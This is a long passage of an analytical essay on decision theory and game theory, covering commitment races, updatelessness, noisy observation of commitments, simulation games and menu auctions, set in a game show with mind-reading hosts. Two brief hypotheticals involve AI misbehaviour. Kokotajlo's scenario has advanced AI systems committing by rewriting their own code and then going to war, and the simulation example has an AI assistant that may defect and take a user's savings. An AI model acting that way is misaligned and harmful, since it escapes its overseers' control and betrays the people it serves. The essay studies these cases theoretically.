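- If she always refuses a lone committer, she expects $1 × q + $101 × (1 − q).
- If she uses Dacyn's rule, she expects about $101 × q + $1 × (1 − q), because responsive hosts will both commit.

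Refusing is better when q is less than one half. For refusing to be the better policy, then, most hosts must take the chooser's policy into account before they commit, but not every host has to be a good predictor.

A CDT chooser can't keep to the policy, because she always takes the fullest box. If A had committed and B had filled A's box, the policy would require her to leave $101 and take $1. The hosts know she wouldn't, so they add no money. She could still break ties against a lone committer, which costs her nothing because both boxes hold $1. That would discourage hosts from committing, but it wouldn't earn her anything, because neither host would add money anyway.

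She could follow the policy if she bound herself to it early enough, as with the explosive collar. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, notes that CDT agents can commit in advance to whatever policy will benefit them, but only where the commitment influences what others do. If a CDT chooser can bind herself only after A has committed, she can no longer influence A but can still influence B, so she binds herself to Dacyn's rule.

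*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) gives an example in which a threat takes the place of the commitment. A researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market, costing him and a wealthy trading program at least $150 million each. Once he releases the virus, the program has a day to stop it by paying him $100 million. He is cautious and can predict the program perfectly, so he releases the virus only if he is quite sure the program will pay. A CDT program would pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million, so he releases the virus. If the program were certain to refuse, he would not release it.

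A policy of refusing protects the program because the researcher reads the program before he acts. A host that committed without predicting the chooser would be like a researcher who released the virus without first reading the program.

eva_ has raised a logical objection to FDT's case for ignoring threats. The case seems to need three claims: people don't threaten those who ignore threats, I ignore threats, and I have just received a threat. At most two of them can be true. The chooser faces the same difficulty if A has committed although her policy should have prevented it, because she then has to reason about a situation that her own premises rule out.

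The objection is strongest when the hosts are perfect predictors. If they sometimes make mistakes, the first claim becomes "people rarely threaten those who ignore threats", which is consistent with the other two. She can then treat A's commitment as one of the rare cases and compare policies using q, as above.

### Logical time in more detail

Dacyn's table is right if A's commitment is settled and the chooser responds to it, while the opposite table is right if her policy is settled and A responds to that. Which comes first depends on logical time rather than clock time.

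*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (abramdemski, 2018), the post that introduced logical time, presents it as an informal aid to intuition. Suppose a chess player thinks about moving her bishop, plays out the game in her head, sees that she would lose, and decides against the move. Her actual move depends on the imagined game, even though nobody played it, so her move comes after that game in logical time.

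An agent that predicts something is trying to be logically later than the thing it predicts, so two agents that predict each other are competing to be later. Being later is an advantage in matching pennies but a disadvantage in Chicken, where two drivers race toward each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but both die if neither swerves. A driver who correctly predicts that the other will go straight has to swerve, so he would rather be the one whose decision the other has to predict.

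In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, so according to abramdemski, each player is in effect later than the other. He leaves open whether this loop makes sense or is a flaw in traditional game theory.

He also describes a model of logical time in which a program proves every theorem in order of proof length, so facts with shorter proofs come earlier. Suppose the chooser's decision takes 1,000 lines to prove from her own axioms, but a host with stronger axioms can prove what she will do in 10. To her, the prediction seems to come first, at line 10, so she concludes that she can't influence it. An outsider can see that the prediction depends on her decision and that she would do better to act as if she controlled it.

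This puzzle arises because a player in the model can be later in two ways, by using longer proofs or by using a stronger logic. The chooser is later in one way and the host in the other. abramdemski argues that these are largely the same under logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them and improving those probabilities with more computation. Given enough time, logical induction learns to predict what a stronger logic would prove, so having a stronger logic is much like having more time to compute.

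Two agents of this kind can still predict each other well, because each can study how similar agents behave in similar situations. But a predictor that doesn't run the whole computation always has some chance of being wrong, so the predicted agent's actual decision adds a little information, which breaks the loop of mutual prediction. A host can commit early based on a quick prediction of the chooser, but this increases the risk of misjudging her policy.

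This helps describe the disagreement about the hosts but doesn't settle it. The hosts can model the chooser, and she can reason about why a host would commit, so each side has some claim to be later in logical time. The commenter dranorter, replying to abramdemski, asked when agents would have an incentive to use compatible notions of logical time. In the hosts' game, A benefits if its commitment comes first, and the chooser benefits if her policy does.

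### When the better predictor gets less

Updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT, puts the policy first by definition. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, even if it would now prefer to do something else.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice pays p² dollars. She pays nothing if she shows a low card, but if she always did so, Bob would know that a hidden card was high, and she would pay $1 half the time, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she pays only 25 cents. A UDT agent therefore keeps even a low card hidden and pays 25 cents that it could have avoided by showing the card.

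Soares and Fallenstein describe a harder problem for UDT, taken from a 2011 post by Slepnev. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise neither gets anything. One player is a human and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate the human completely.

The human doesn't know the details of UDT but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing. He writes 9 and gets $9, while the agent gets $1 even though it is the better predictor.

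The game has many Nash equilibria, because any two numbers that add up to 10 are best replies to each other. A player can choose the equilibrium he prefers if the other player takes his number as given. His best choice is 9, because if he wrote 10, the other player would get nothing whatever she wrote and would have no reason to write 0.

The agent would not have done better with a policy of always writing 5. The human was relying on the agent's reputation, not on a model of its policy, so he would still have written 9 and both would have got nothing. If he had known about the policy, he would have written 5 too. The chooser's policy has the same limitation against a host that commits without reading her.

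*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a smaller version of the game, in which the players choose numbers from 0 to 3 and get paid if the total is at most 3. The serious options are 1 and 2.

| | Other writes 1 | Other writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player writes 1 | $1, $1 | $1, $2 |
| Player writes 2 | $2, $1 | $0, $0 |

Commenters pointed out that this game is closer to Chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma, because the best reply to a player who writes 2 is to write 1. Even an imperfect predictor can lose out. Suppose it predicts the human's number correctly with probability p and writes the best reply to its prediction. The human gets $1 for certain by writing 1 and expects $2p by writing 2, so he does better with 2 whenever the predictor is right more than half the time.

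One commenter noted that a rock resting on the gas pedal would beat any intelligent opponent at Chicken. Another objected that a rock has no preferences and so can't win anything. That is a fair point about the word "win", but a player with preferences can still benefit from being as unresponsive as a rock.

In the game show, the mind-reading hosts are in the position of the UDT agent. They fill the boxes for an FDT chooser because they can see her policy and she doesn't respond to what they do. A host that commits without reading her takes the human's position instead. Each side therefore has a reason to be the first to stop paying attention to the other.

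### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo considers "consequentialists", agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. An agent that commits first can therefore largely control what the others do.

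"First" here refers to the order in which an agent learns things, not to clock time. Each agent learns about the others along its own subjective timeline, and at any point it gives in to the commitments it has learned about so far. An agent that keeps thinking may discover that another agent has committed, and then has to adapt, so it may commit before it has thought very much.

If two agents commit without knowing of each other's commitments, both can lose badly, like two drivers who each throw away the steering wheel. Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with advanced AI systems, which could make binding commitments by changing their own code. In his example, two such systems commit to punishing anyone who makes an unfair demand, but they use different standard formulas for a fair division. When they meet many years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war.

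He considers the objection that capable agents would foresee this problem. They would have a reason to learn more before committing, and they would benefit as a group from doing so. But each can gain by committing a little earlier, so they may commit before they are wise enough to do it well. He holds this view tentatively and says he isn't certain the problem is big.

Two committed hosts don't run this risk, but if A commits alone, A and the chooser can both lose. If A commits because it expects her to adapt, but she has fixed a policy of refusing lone committers, A's chance falls from one half to 0, she gets $1 instead of $101, and only B benefits.

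Defenders of updatelessness reply that a sound agent should never need to avoid information. It can learn that A has committed and still do what its earlier self would have wanted, so learning can't make it exploitable. On this view, the race arises because agents mistakenly always give the best reply to whatever they have learned. Information could still hurt the agent if an opponent punished it for knowing something, but the punishment would usually leave the opponent worse off too.

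This reply is right that an agent can learn a fact without letting it change its decision. But the agent has to decide in advance, using the beliefs it has at the time, which facts may change its decision. It can't look at all the facts and then choose which ones to use, because that choice would depend on the facts. If it ignores A's commitment, A can't exploit it, but it loses money to a host that was going to commit regardless. If it responds to the commitment, it gets that money but gives other hosts a reason to commit.

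DiGiovanni adds that updatelessness doesn't help much when both sides have it. If two updateless agents each refuse to let their demand depend on the other's, they are again playing a simultaneous game of Chicken. Suppose two such agents play the number game with a limit of 3, and each believes the other has a 60% chance of writing 1. Writing 2 then has an expected payoff of $1.20, compared with $1 for writing 1, so both write 2 and get nothing. Each made the best choice given its beliefs, but nothing guaranteed that those beliefs would match what the other agent did.

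A common proposal is to make a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. The chooser's milder threat follows this idea, since a lone committer ends up slightly worse off than if it had waited. DiGiovanni argues that the proposal works only if the other side independently adopts it or responds to one's policy, and he doubts that either is assured. An agent that refuses to respond to others should expect some of them to do the same.

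He also examines Yudkowsky's suggestion for parties who disagree about what is fair. Each party starts from the outcome it considers fair and will accept outcomes that are less fair to itself, as long as they are also slightly worse for the other party. For example, if a party considers payoffs of 100 each fair, it might next accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The two can usually reach an agreement that avoids open conflict, and neither gains by starting with a greedier demand.

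DiGiovanni objects that a party might refuse to take part. If it expects the other to back down, it may worry that agreeing to the procedure would make conflict less damaging and so encourage the other to demand more. The other could promise not to demand more, but would then have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure.

### Several updateless agents

Researchers haven't agreed on how to extend UDT to games between several UDT agents. A lone UDT agent can treat the other players as part of its environment and choose the policy that gets the best response from them. When there are two, each agent's best policy depends on the other's, and both are supposed to choose before observing anything. A UDT agent can bully opponents who always give their best reply, but it lacks this advantage against another UDT agent.

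*Embedded Agency* notes that even for one agent, UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. With another agent in the game, these situations include everything the other might be thinking, including its thoughts about the first agent. Logical uncertainty makes this harder, because an agent that hasn't yet worked out what its opponent's reasoning implies has to think for longer, and in doing so it learns something new. To stay fully updateless, it would have to fix its policy immediately, relying on poor guesses.

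The agents also need a way to settle on the same equilibrium. abramdemski suggests that an agent forecasts what will happen in a game by looking at simpler versions of it, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. In this sense, every game is a repeated game, even if the players meet only once. Agents could therefore use strategies such as tit-for-tat, in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. This could let them cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma.

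But repetition allows bad outcomes as well as good ones. The folk theorem shows that almost any outcome can be an equilibrium of a repeated game if the players care enough about the future. One reason is that a player has to learn how the other behaves while also teaching the other how to behave. For example, a player in Chicken could test whether going straight teaches the other to swerve, and so learn to always go straight.

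abramdemski reports that agents based on logical induction roughly converge on correlated equilibria with one another. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means they both defect. They learn from all the similar games, but each considers only the payoff from its current decision, which leads to worse results even in that decision.

So in the hosts' game, the chooser's policy has a clear advantage only if the hosts respond to it. If A is also updateless and has fixed a policy of committing whatever the chooser does, UDT doesn't determine whose policy comes first.

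### Settling the order by assumption

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* avoids this dispute by assuming that earlier players respond to later moves. Its players take turns, can see every previous move, and are never indifferent between two outcomes. Like a one-boxer, each player believes that earlier players would have anticipated any other choice she made. All the players know the outcome in advance, so the solution has to be an outcome that they would still bring about after predicting it.

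The method starts with the first move and works forward, using two rules:

- Discard an outcome if a player on the way to it, on predicting it, could switch to a branch where every remaining outcome is better for that player.
- If every remaining outcome in one branch is better for the player whose turn it is than every remaining outcome elsewhere, the player takes that branch.

In the paper's assurance game, Peter first decides whether to trust Mary. If he doesn't, both get 0. If he does, Mary can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and Peter −1. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, found by working backwards, Mary would cheat if trusted, so Peter doesn't trust her and both get 0.

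The new method begins with Peter. If he predicted that Mary would cheat, he would refuse to trust her, since that gets him 0 instead of −1, and she would never have the chance to cheat. That outcome contradicts the prediction, so the first rule excludes it. Peter then chooses between 0 for not trusting Mary and 1 for trusting her, so he trusts her. Mary cooperates because it is the only option that hasn't been ruled out.

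The paper proves that every finite game of this kind without chance moves has exactly one such equilibrium. It also proves that the equilibrium is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. In some games, however, one player does worse than in the subgame-perfect result.

A two-boxer would object that Mary can see Peter has already trusted her, so nothing prevents her from taking 2. According to the theory, however, a player who believes she is perfectly predictable can't consistently expect to cheat someone who would have foreseen it. The theory's results follow from that belief, so a player who doesn't share it has no reason to act on them.

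One might expect this theory to favor the chooser over a host that commits. But consider a simplified game in which A decides whether to commit, B always waits, and the chooser then either adopts Dacyn's rule or refuses A's box. With ε at 0.0001, the payoffs are:

| | A's chance of winning | Chooser gets |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50% | $101 |
| A commits and she adopts Dacyn's rule | 98.99% | $99.99 |
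| A commits and she refuses A's box | 0% | $1 |

If A predicted a refusal, it would wait and win half the time, so the first rule excludes refusal. A then has a 50% chance of winning if it waits and a 98.99% chance if it commits, so it commits, and she adopts Dacyn's rule. The host gets the outcome it wants, as it does when one works backwards from her last move.

Mary benefits from being predictable because Peter wants her to do what she ends up doing. The chooser, by contrast, would need A to respond to a threat that she never carries out. The theory can't represent such threats because it assigns no behavior to points in the game that the players don't reach. It therefore gives priority to the later player's actual move, while the case against lone committers requires giving priority to her whole policy.

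*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny 2017) extends the approach to games where players move simultaneously. The method discards every outcome that gives some player less than she could guarantee herself, then repeats this with the outcomes that remain. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual cooperation survives. Some games have no surviving outcome, but when there is one, it is unique and Pareto-optimal.

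In Chicken, for example, suppose each driver gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 3. Swerving guarantees at least 1, so the method discards the crash. With the crash gone, going straight guarantees 3, so each driver rules out every outcome that gives him less than 3. No outcome gives both drivers 3, so none is left.

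## Whether a commitment can be seen

In Dacyn's two-host example, A gains by committing because the chooser knows about the commitment and changes her policy. The hosts can read her mind, but the rules give her no way to read theirs. She sees the boxes before she picks one, and could infer from $1 in B's box that A gave nothing, but not whether A had committed to that in advance. By then, B would already have responded to her policy. The commitment can help A only if she learns of it or guesses it before she settles that policy.

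### Announced, suspected and secret commitments

Suppose B waits. The chooser takes the emptier box unless she believes that A has committed, in which case she adopts Dacyn's rule in A's favor. With ε at 0.0001, A's chances of winning are:

| | A commits | A waits |
|---|---|---|
| She can check what A has done | 98.99% | 50% |
| She can't check, but believes that A has committed | 98.99% | 98.99% |
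| She can't check, and believes that A has waited | 0% | 50% |

The argument for committing first assumes that A can announce its commitment and prove it. If A commits secretly, it never wins, because she keeps choosing the emptier box, which will be B's. If she knows about the commitment, A wins 98.99% of the time. So if A isn't sure that she will find out, it should commit only if the chance that she will is above about 51%.

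The chooser might also infer the commitment by considering what A would want to do. If she does, A wins 98.99% of the time whether or not it has really committed, because her rule depends only on the money in A's box, which A can't change. But this inference helps A only if something distinguishes A from B. If the hosts are alike, the same reasoning applies to B, and a chooser who concludes that both have committed expects $1 from either box and has no reason to favor A.

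She does better with Dacyn's rule once she thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that A has committed. If A has waited, she gets $101 by taking the emptier box and at least $99.99 by using Dacyn's rule. If A has committed, she gets $1 by taking the emptier box and $99.99 by using Dacyn's rule.

When she can't see commitments, her trust or suspicion of the hosts can sustain itself. If she trusts them to wait, a host would lose by committing, so they wait and she gets $101. If she suspects A of committing, A almost always wins and has no reason to wait. She would therefore benefit from being unable to hear announcements, provided that the hosts know she can't hear them and that she doesn't suspect one of them anyway.

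### Bagwell's example

Other players may see a commitment only imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even a slight imperfection eliminates the leader's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, in which a leader and a follower each choose between two moves, S and C. The leader's payoff is listed first.

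| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and the follower move at the same time, C is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The leader therefore plays C, the follower's best response is also C, and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's move before choosing, she copies it, so the leader plays S and gets 5 rather than 4.

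Now suppose the follower sees a signal, s or c, that is wrong with probability δ. If the leader always played S in equilibrium, the follower would know this before looking, treat the signal c as an error, and play S after either signal. The leader could then switch to C and get 6 instead of 5. So there is no equilibrium in which the leader always plays S, even if δ is one in a million. The only equilibrium in fixed strategies is the one from simultaneous play, where the leader plays C and the follower plays C whatever she sees.

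The trouble is that a follower who is certain of the leader's move learns nothing from the signal. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. If the leader occasionally plays C, the signal is worth attending to again. The game has an equilibrium of this kind for any δ below one quarter:

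- The leader plays S with probability 1 − δ.
- The follower plays S after the signal s. After the signal c, she plays S with probability (1 − 4δ)/(2 − 4δ).

With δ at 0.01, the leader plays S 99% of the time. When the follower sees c, either the leader played S and the signal was wrong, which has probability 0.99 × 0.01, or the leader played C and the signal was right, which has probability 0.01 × 0.99. These are equally likely, so she is indifferent between her moves and can play S 49% of the time. That makes the leader indifferent too, with an expected payoff of about 4.99, almost the full 5.

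The leader's payoff in this equilibrium falls gradually as the signal gets worse, to about 4.88 when δ is 0.1 and 4.5 when δ is 0.25. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which the leader plays S with probability only δ and gets about 4.01 when δ is 0.01. Bagwell is therefore right that noise removes the leader's guarantee of a good result, but the good result remains possible.

Van Damme and Hurkens developed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the equilibrium close to the leader's outcome. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, asked where players would end up if they learned from experience, and mostly got the opposite answer. In finite populations that drift toward better strategies and occasionally make mistakes, play settles on C when the population is larger than 1/δ, or 100 players if the signal is wrong 1% of the time. In infinite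 populations that change smoothly, play can also settle on C, and the range of starting points that lead there doesn't vanish as the noise does. Play always settles on the leader's outcome only when players continuously switch to best replies against the whole population, which Oechssler and Schlag think requires them to know an unrealistic amount.

In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found that in games with several leaders or followers, at least one of the original subgame-perfect outcomes always approximately survives when commitments are observed with slight noise. They stress that this requires generic payoffs, which roughly means payoffs without coincidental ties. The hosts' game has many ties, so the result may not hold there.

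Noise seems to harm A less than it harms Bagwell's leader, though. Bagwell's leader is tempted to switch to C once the follower expects S, but A has no such temptation once the chooser favors its box, because it can't improve its chances by giving money to B. The chooser also loses very little by acting on a false report. If a source that is wrong 1% of the time reports that A has committed, she should switch to Dacyn's rule unless she had thought the chance of a commitment was below about one in 10,000. If she had been completely certain that A would wait, she would dismiss the report, as Bagwell's follower dismisses the signal c.

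### How people treat a noisy signal

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim on students in Berlin. The payoffs had the same structure as Bagwell's. The leader earned 4.80 German marks if both players chose S, 3.20 if both chose C, and 6.40 by choosing C against a follower who chose S. In the sessions with noise, the leader's decision went inside a sealed envelope. A draw from 100 numbered chips then determined whether the experimenters wrote the true move or the false one on the outside.

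Three groups of 40 students played five rounds each, with signals that were right 100%, 99% or 90% of the time. Another 22 students played ten rounds at 90%. Half of each group were leaders throughout, and nobody met the same opponent twice. The share of leaders who chose S was:

| Accuracy of the signal | Leaders | First round | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 75% | 70% | 77% |
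| 99% | 20 | 65% | 95% | 83% |
| 90%, five rounds | 20 | 35% | 70% | 51% |
| 90%, ten rounds | 11 | 27% | 82% | 71% |

Bagwell's equilibrium in fixed strategies predicts that experienced leaders will choose C when there is noise, but they moved toward S. The low share of S in the last round without noise is odd, because leading is safest then. Huck and Müller thought that the students had understood the game by the second round and were getting bored.

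They concluded that experienced players may have reached the mixed equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favor. The leaders' choices fit this, but the followers' choices suggest that most of them simply acted as if the signal were true. In the noisy sessions, followers who saw the signal c chose C in 88 of 102 cases, or 86%. In the mixed equilibrium they would do so only 51% of the time with 1% noise and 62.5% with 10% noise. After the signal s, they chose C only about 8% of the time. Against a follower who treats the signal as true, S is the leader's better move whenever the signal is wrong less than a quarter of the time, and the leader doesn't have to randomise.

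In *To commit or not to commit*, leaders chose whether to lead. *Stackelberg beats cournot*, also by Huck, Müller and Normann, reports an earlier experiment on the same market in which roles were assigned and followers saw the leader's output perfectly. Among players who changed partners, leaders produced an average of 10.19 units over ten rounds instead of the predicted 12. Followers produced 8.32, although the best reply to 10.19 is about 6.9. At those average outputs the leader earns about 56, which is less than the 64 from simultaneous play. Leaders therefore lost their advantage in this larger market even though followers saw their output perfectly, whereas leaders in the small game kept most of theirs despite the noise.

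The subjects in these experiments were people playing for a few marks, so the results can't settle how an ideal reasoner would treat a surprising signal. But in the game show, the player who has to notice a commitment is the human chooser, not a superintelligent host. If she takes announcements at face value, as most of the students did, A can benefit from committing even when she has some reason to doubt the announcement.

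### Paying to look

A follower might be able to see a commitment perfectly, but only at a cost. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small cost makes the equilibrium payoffs in many standard games the same as if the follower couldn't observe the leader at all. These games include the usual models of firms choosing prices or quantities. A follower who already knows what the leader will do has no reason to pay to see it, and if the leader expects nobody to look, it has no reason to make the move it would choose if it were observed. The advantage of committing returns if the players are less than fully rational.

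If the players can randomise, the leader in Bagwell's two-by-two game can still average the full 5 when looking is costly. Let k be the cost of looking, in the same units as the payoffs, and suppose it is less than one half. The leader plays S with probability 1 − k and C otherwise. The follower looks half the time and otherwise plays S without looking. Looking gains her 1 whenever the leader has played C, so the average gain is k, which equals the cost. The leader gets 5 from S, and 4 or 6 with equal probability from C, so it is indifferent between them. When k is small, the threat of inspection is enough to keep the leader playing S nearly all the time.

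*Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck, 2026) gives an example in which paying to look leaves a game with no equilibrium. Ann and Bob play a version of matching pennies in which Ann wants to match Bob's choice. She can pay any amount from 0 to 1, and any positive payment lets her see what he chose. If she pays nothing, Bob can randomise and she loses one half on average. If she pays a cent, she loses only the cent, but half a cent would have bought the same information. There is no smallest positive payment, so she has no best payment, and Dacyn's ε has no best value for the same reason.

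Greinecker and his co-authors trace the problem to the sudden jump from knowing nothing to knowing everything. They prove that equilibria exist in a class of games where the probabilities of signals change continuously with the players' actions, and apply this result to a game between two firms where the follower sees the leader's output with noise. In their approach, some noise makes the game easier to analyse.

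### Games with simulation

Another way to learn what a player will do is to run a copy of it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies two-player games in which one player, the simulator, can give up c in payoff to learn the other's move and then give the best reply. The motivating case is AI agents whose source code is available. The simulation reveals the exact move, including the result of any randomising, and the simulated player can't tell whether it is being simulated.

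Simulation differs from ordinary leadership in who controls whether the commitment is observed. A Stackelberg leader commits knowing that the follower will see the commitment. Here the simulator decides whether to look, and gives up some payoff to do so, while the simulated player has to guess how likely it is to be simulated.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If she trusts Bobble and it cooperates, each gains $25,000. If it defects, it takes her savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. She can also walk out. Bobble shares some of its code, which lets her pay $7,000 for a simulation and then trust Bobble only if it is going to cooperate. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

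| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without the middle row, Bobble would take the money if she trusted it, so she walks out and both get nothing. With simulation, that outcome is still an equilibrium, but there is a better one:

- Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Bobble then expects 150 × 1/6 = 25 from defecting, the same as from cooperating.
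- Bobble defects with probability 7/100. By simulating, Alice avoids an average loss of 100 × 0.07 = 7, exactly what the simulation costs.

Alice expects a gain of $16,250 and Bobble expects $25,000. They can't eliminate defection, because Alice would stop paying to simulate if Bobble always cooperated. If simulation becomes cheaper, Bobble defects less, but Alice still simulates 5/6 of the time. With these payoffs, both gain as long as a simulation costs less than $20,000.

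The single host who was tempted to leave box B empty is in Bobble's position. A contract solved the problem, but only because the chooser knew about it. If she could pay to inspect the host's plans, she would have reason to trust the host most of the time even without a contract.

Kovařík and his co-authors prove that cheap simulation can help both players in every "generalized trust game", apart from some games with ties. These are games in which both players would do better than in any Nash equilibrium if the simulated player could openly commit to a fixed move. In that case lack of trust is the only obstacle. In other games the effects vary:

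- In a two-player zero-sum game, simulation can help only the simulator.
- Simulation can hurt both players if they need privacy. In one example, two people would start a business together, but one could simulate the other's choice of password and steal the profits. The other foresees this and refuses to take part.
- Simulation can hurt the simulator, even when it is free and voluntary.

That last possibility arises in this game, where the simulator picks the row and its payoff comes first:

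| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Left is always better for the column player, so the simulator plays Down and gets 2, while the column player gets 1. If the simulator looks first, the column player becomes the leader and can choose Right, knowing that the simulator will see it and reply with Up. The column player then gets 2 and the simulator gets 1.

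The hosts are simulators who can read the chooser's mind without giving anything up, and this lets her lead in the same way, without leaving them worse off as a group. But the model assumes that a simulator always gives the best reply to what it has learned, and a host that commits to giving nothing, whatever it reads in her mind, refuses to do that. The model therefore describes the game eva_ had in mind but leaves out the move Dacyn recommended.

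### Seeing the odds but not the move

If a player randomises, a simulation may reveal its probabilities without revealing what it will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make simulation useless. In the paper's trust game, Alice gains 20 if she trusts Bob's robot and it cooperates, loses 100 if it defects, and pays 2 to simulate it. If the robot always cooperated, Bob could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after simulating. He can keep lowering the rate until it reaches about 83.3%, where trusting the robot gains her nothing on average. Simulating is then not worth its cost, so she doesn't simulate, and without simulation she walks out.

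Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the robot partially, gaining 10 if it cooperates and losing only 25 if it defects. Full trust is better for her only if the robot cooperates at least 88.2% of the time. Bob prefers full trust to partial trust at that rate, so he has a reason not to choose a lower one. Alice's expected gain from full trust at that rate is about 5.9, more than the cost of simulating. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob mostly uses a robot with this cooperation rate and occasionally one that always defects, and both players benefit if the cost of simulating is low. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues also prove that seeing only the odds can't help when the simulated player can observe the other's move before acting.

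Bob lowers his cooperation rate and the chooser prefers a small ε because each wants to offer the other player just enough to get the desired response. This works for the chooser because B can read her probabilities exactly. A weaker predictor might have to estimate them from her past choices. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) examines leaders whose followers learn a mixed commitment from a limited number of observations. Outside zero-sum games, the ideal commitment is often at the point where the follower would switch to a different reply, so a small error in the estimate can greatly reduce the leader's payoff. A leader may do better with a commitment some distance from that point.

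With ε at 0.0001, B wins 1.01% of the time if it fills A's box. If B had watched 50 earlier games in which A's box held $101, there would be a 60% chance that it had never seen the chooser take B's box, and it might then conclude that giving is pointless. The chooser could raise ε to 0.001, which would give B a 10.1% chance of winning, and B would almost certainly see her take its box at least once in 50 games. Her expected winnings would fall from $99.99 to $90.90, so making her policy visible to a less capable host would cost her about $9.

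## Hosts who pay with their own money

eva_'s case for waiting relies partly on the hosts not caring how much the chooser wins, but they do care if the money is theirs.

Suppose winning the four-box game is worth $1,000 to each host, and the hosts pay for whatever the chooser takes and get the rest of their money back. If all four commit to giving nothing, each has a one-in-four chance of winning and expects $250. If they all wait and the chooser takes the emptiest box, each still puts $100 in every rival's box, because a host that held back would be sure to lose. The chooser leaves with $301, and the three losing hosts pay $100 each. A host therefore expects $250 − ¾ × $100 = $175. When all four commit, each gains $75 at the chooser's expense, whereas in the original game they ended up no better off.

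The rule that hosts can fund only their rivals is specific to that game. More often, someone who wants a particular decision offers to pay for it and owes the money only if that decision is made.

### Common agency and menu auctions

In economics, a principal is a person or firm that rewards someone else, the agent, for acting in its interest. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Common Agency*, consider several principals who independently try to influence the same agent. The hosts are principals in this sense, and the chooser is their common agent. The version closest to the hosts' game is in the same economists' *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (1986), which has these rules:

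- Each host promises the chooser a payment, possibly zero, for each action she might take. This list is the host's menu.
- The hosts submit their menus at the same time. They all know how much each of them values each action.
- The chooser takes the action that brings her the largest total payment, less whatever the action costs her.
- Each host pays what it promised for that action, and nothing for the others.

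The promises are binding, so the lone host's temptation to leave the box empty doesn't arise. Bernheim and Whinston apply the model to construction contracts, lobbying and diners who tip a waiter for better service.

*Sequential Common Agency* (Prat and Rustichini, 1998) uses an example that fits two hosts and four boxes. The numbers are what each host gains if the chooser takes that box, before subtracting anything the host pays her.

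| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 8 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Value to B | 0 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Box 3 has the highest total value, 12, so it is the efficient choice, but the hosts' promises can still lead the chooser to another box. Suppose A promises 7 for box 1, B promises 7 for box 2, and neither promises anything for the other boxes. If the chooser breaks the tie in A's favor, A keeps 1 and B gets nothing. Neither host can do better alone, because a host would have to pay her 7 to move her to box 3 and would gain only 6 from it.

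Bernheim and Whinston rule out such equilibria by considering only "truthful" menus. A host's menu is truthful if the host would keep the same amount whichever box the chooser took, except that it promises nothing for boxes worth less to it than that amount. If a host with a truthful menu values box s at g(s) and keeps n in equilibrium, it promises max(0, g(s) − n) for box s.

In the example, A's truthful promises for the four boxes are 3, 0, 1 and 0, and B's are 0, 3, 2 and 1. The chooser can get 3 from any of the first three boxes, and in equilibrium she takes box 3. A keeps 5 and B keeps 4.

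Bernheim and Whinston prove that a truthful equilibrium always exists and leads to an efficient action. Where both hosts promise something, each host's promise rises by exactly as much as the box's value to that host, so a chooser who compares payments is also comparing total values. A host loses nothing by sticking to truthful menus, because one of its best replies is truthful whatever its rivals do. If the hosts can talk beforehand, only truthful outcomes survive, because from any other equilibrium some group of hosts could agree on a change that benefits all of them and that none of them would then want to break.

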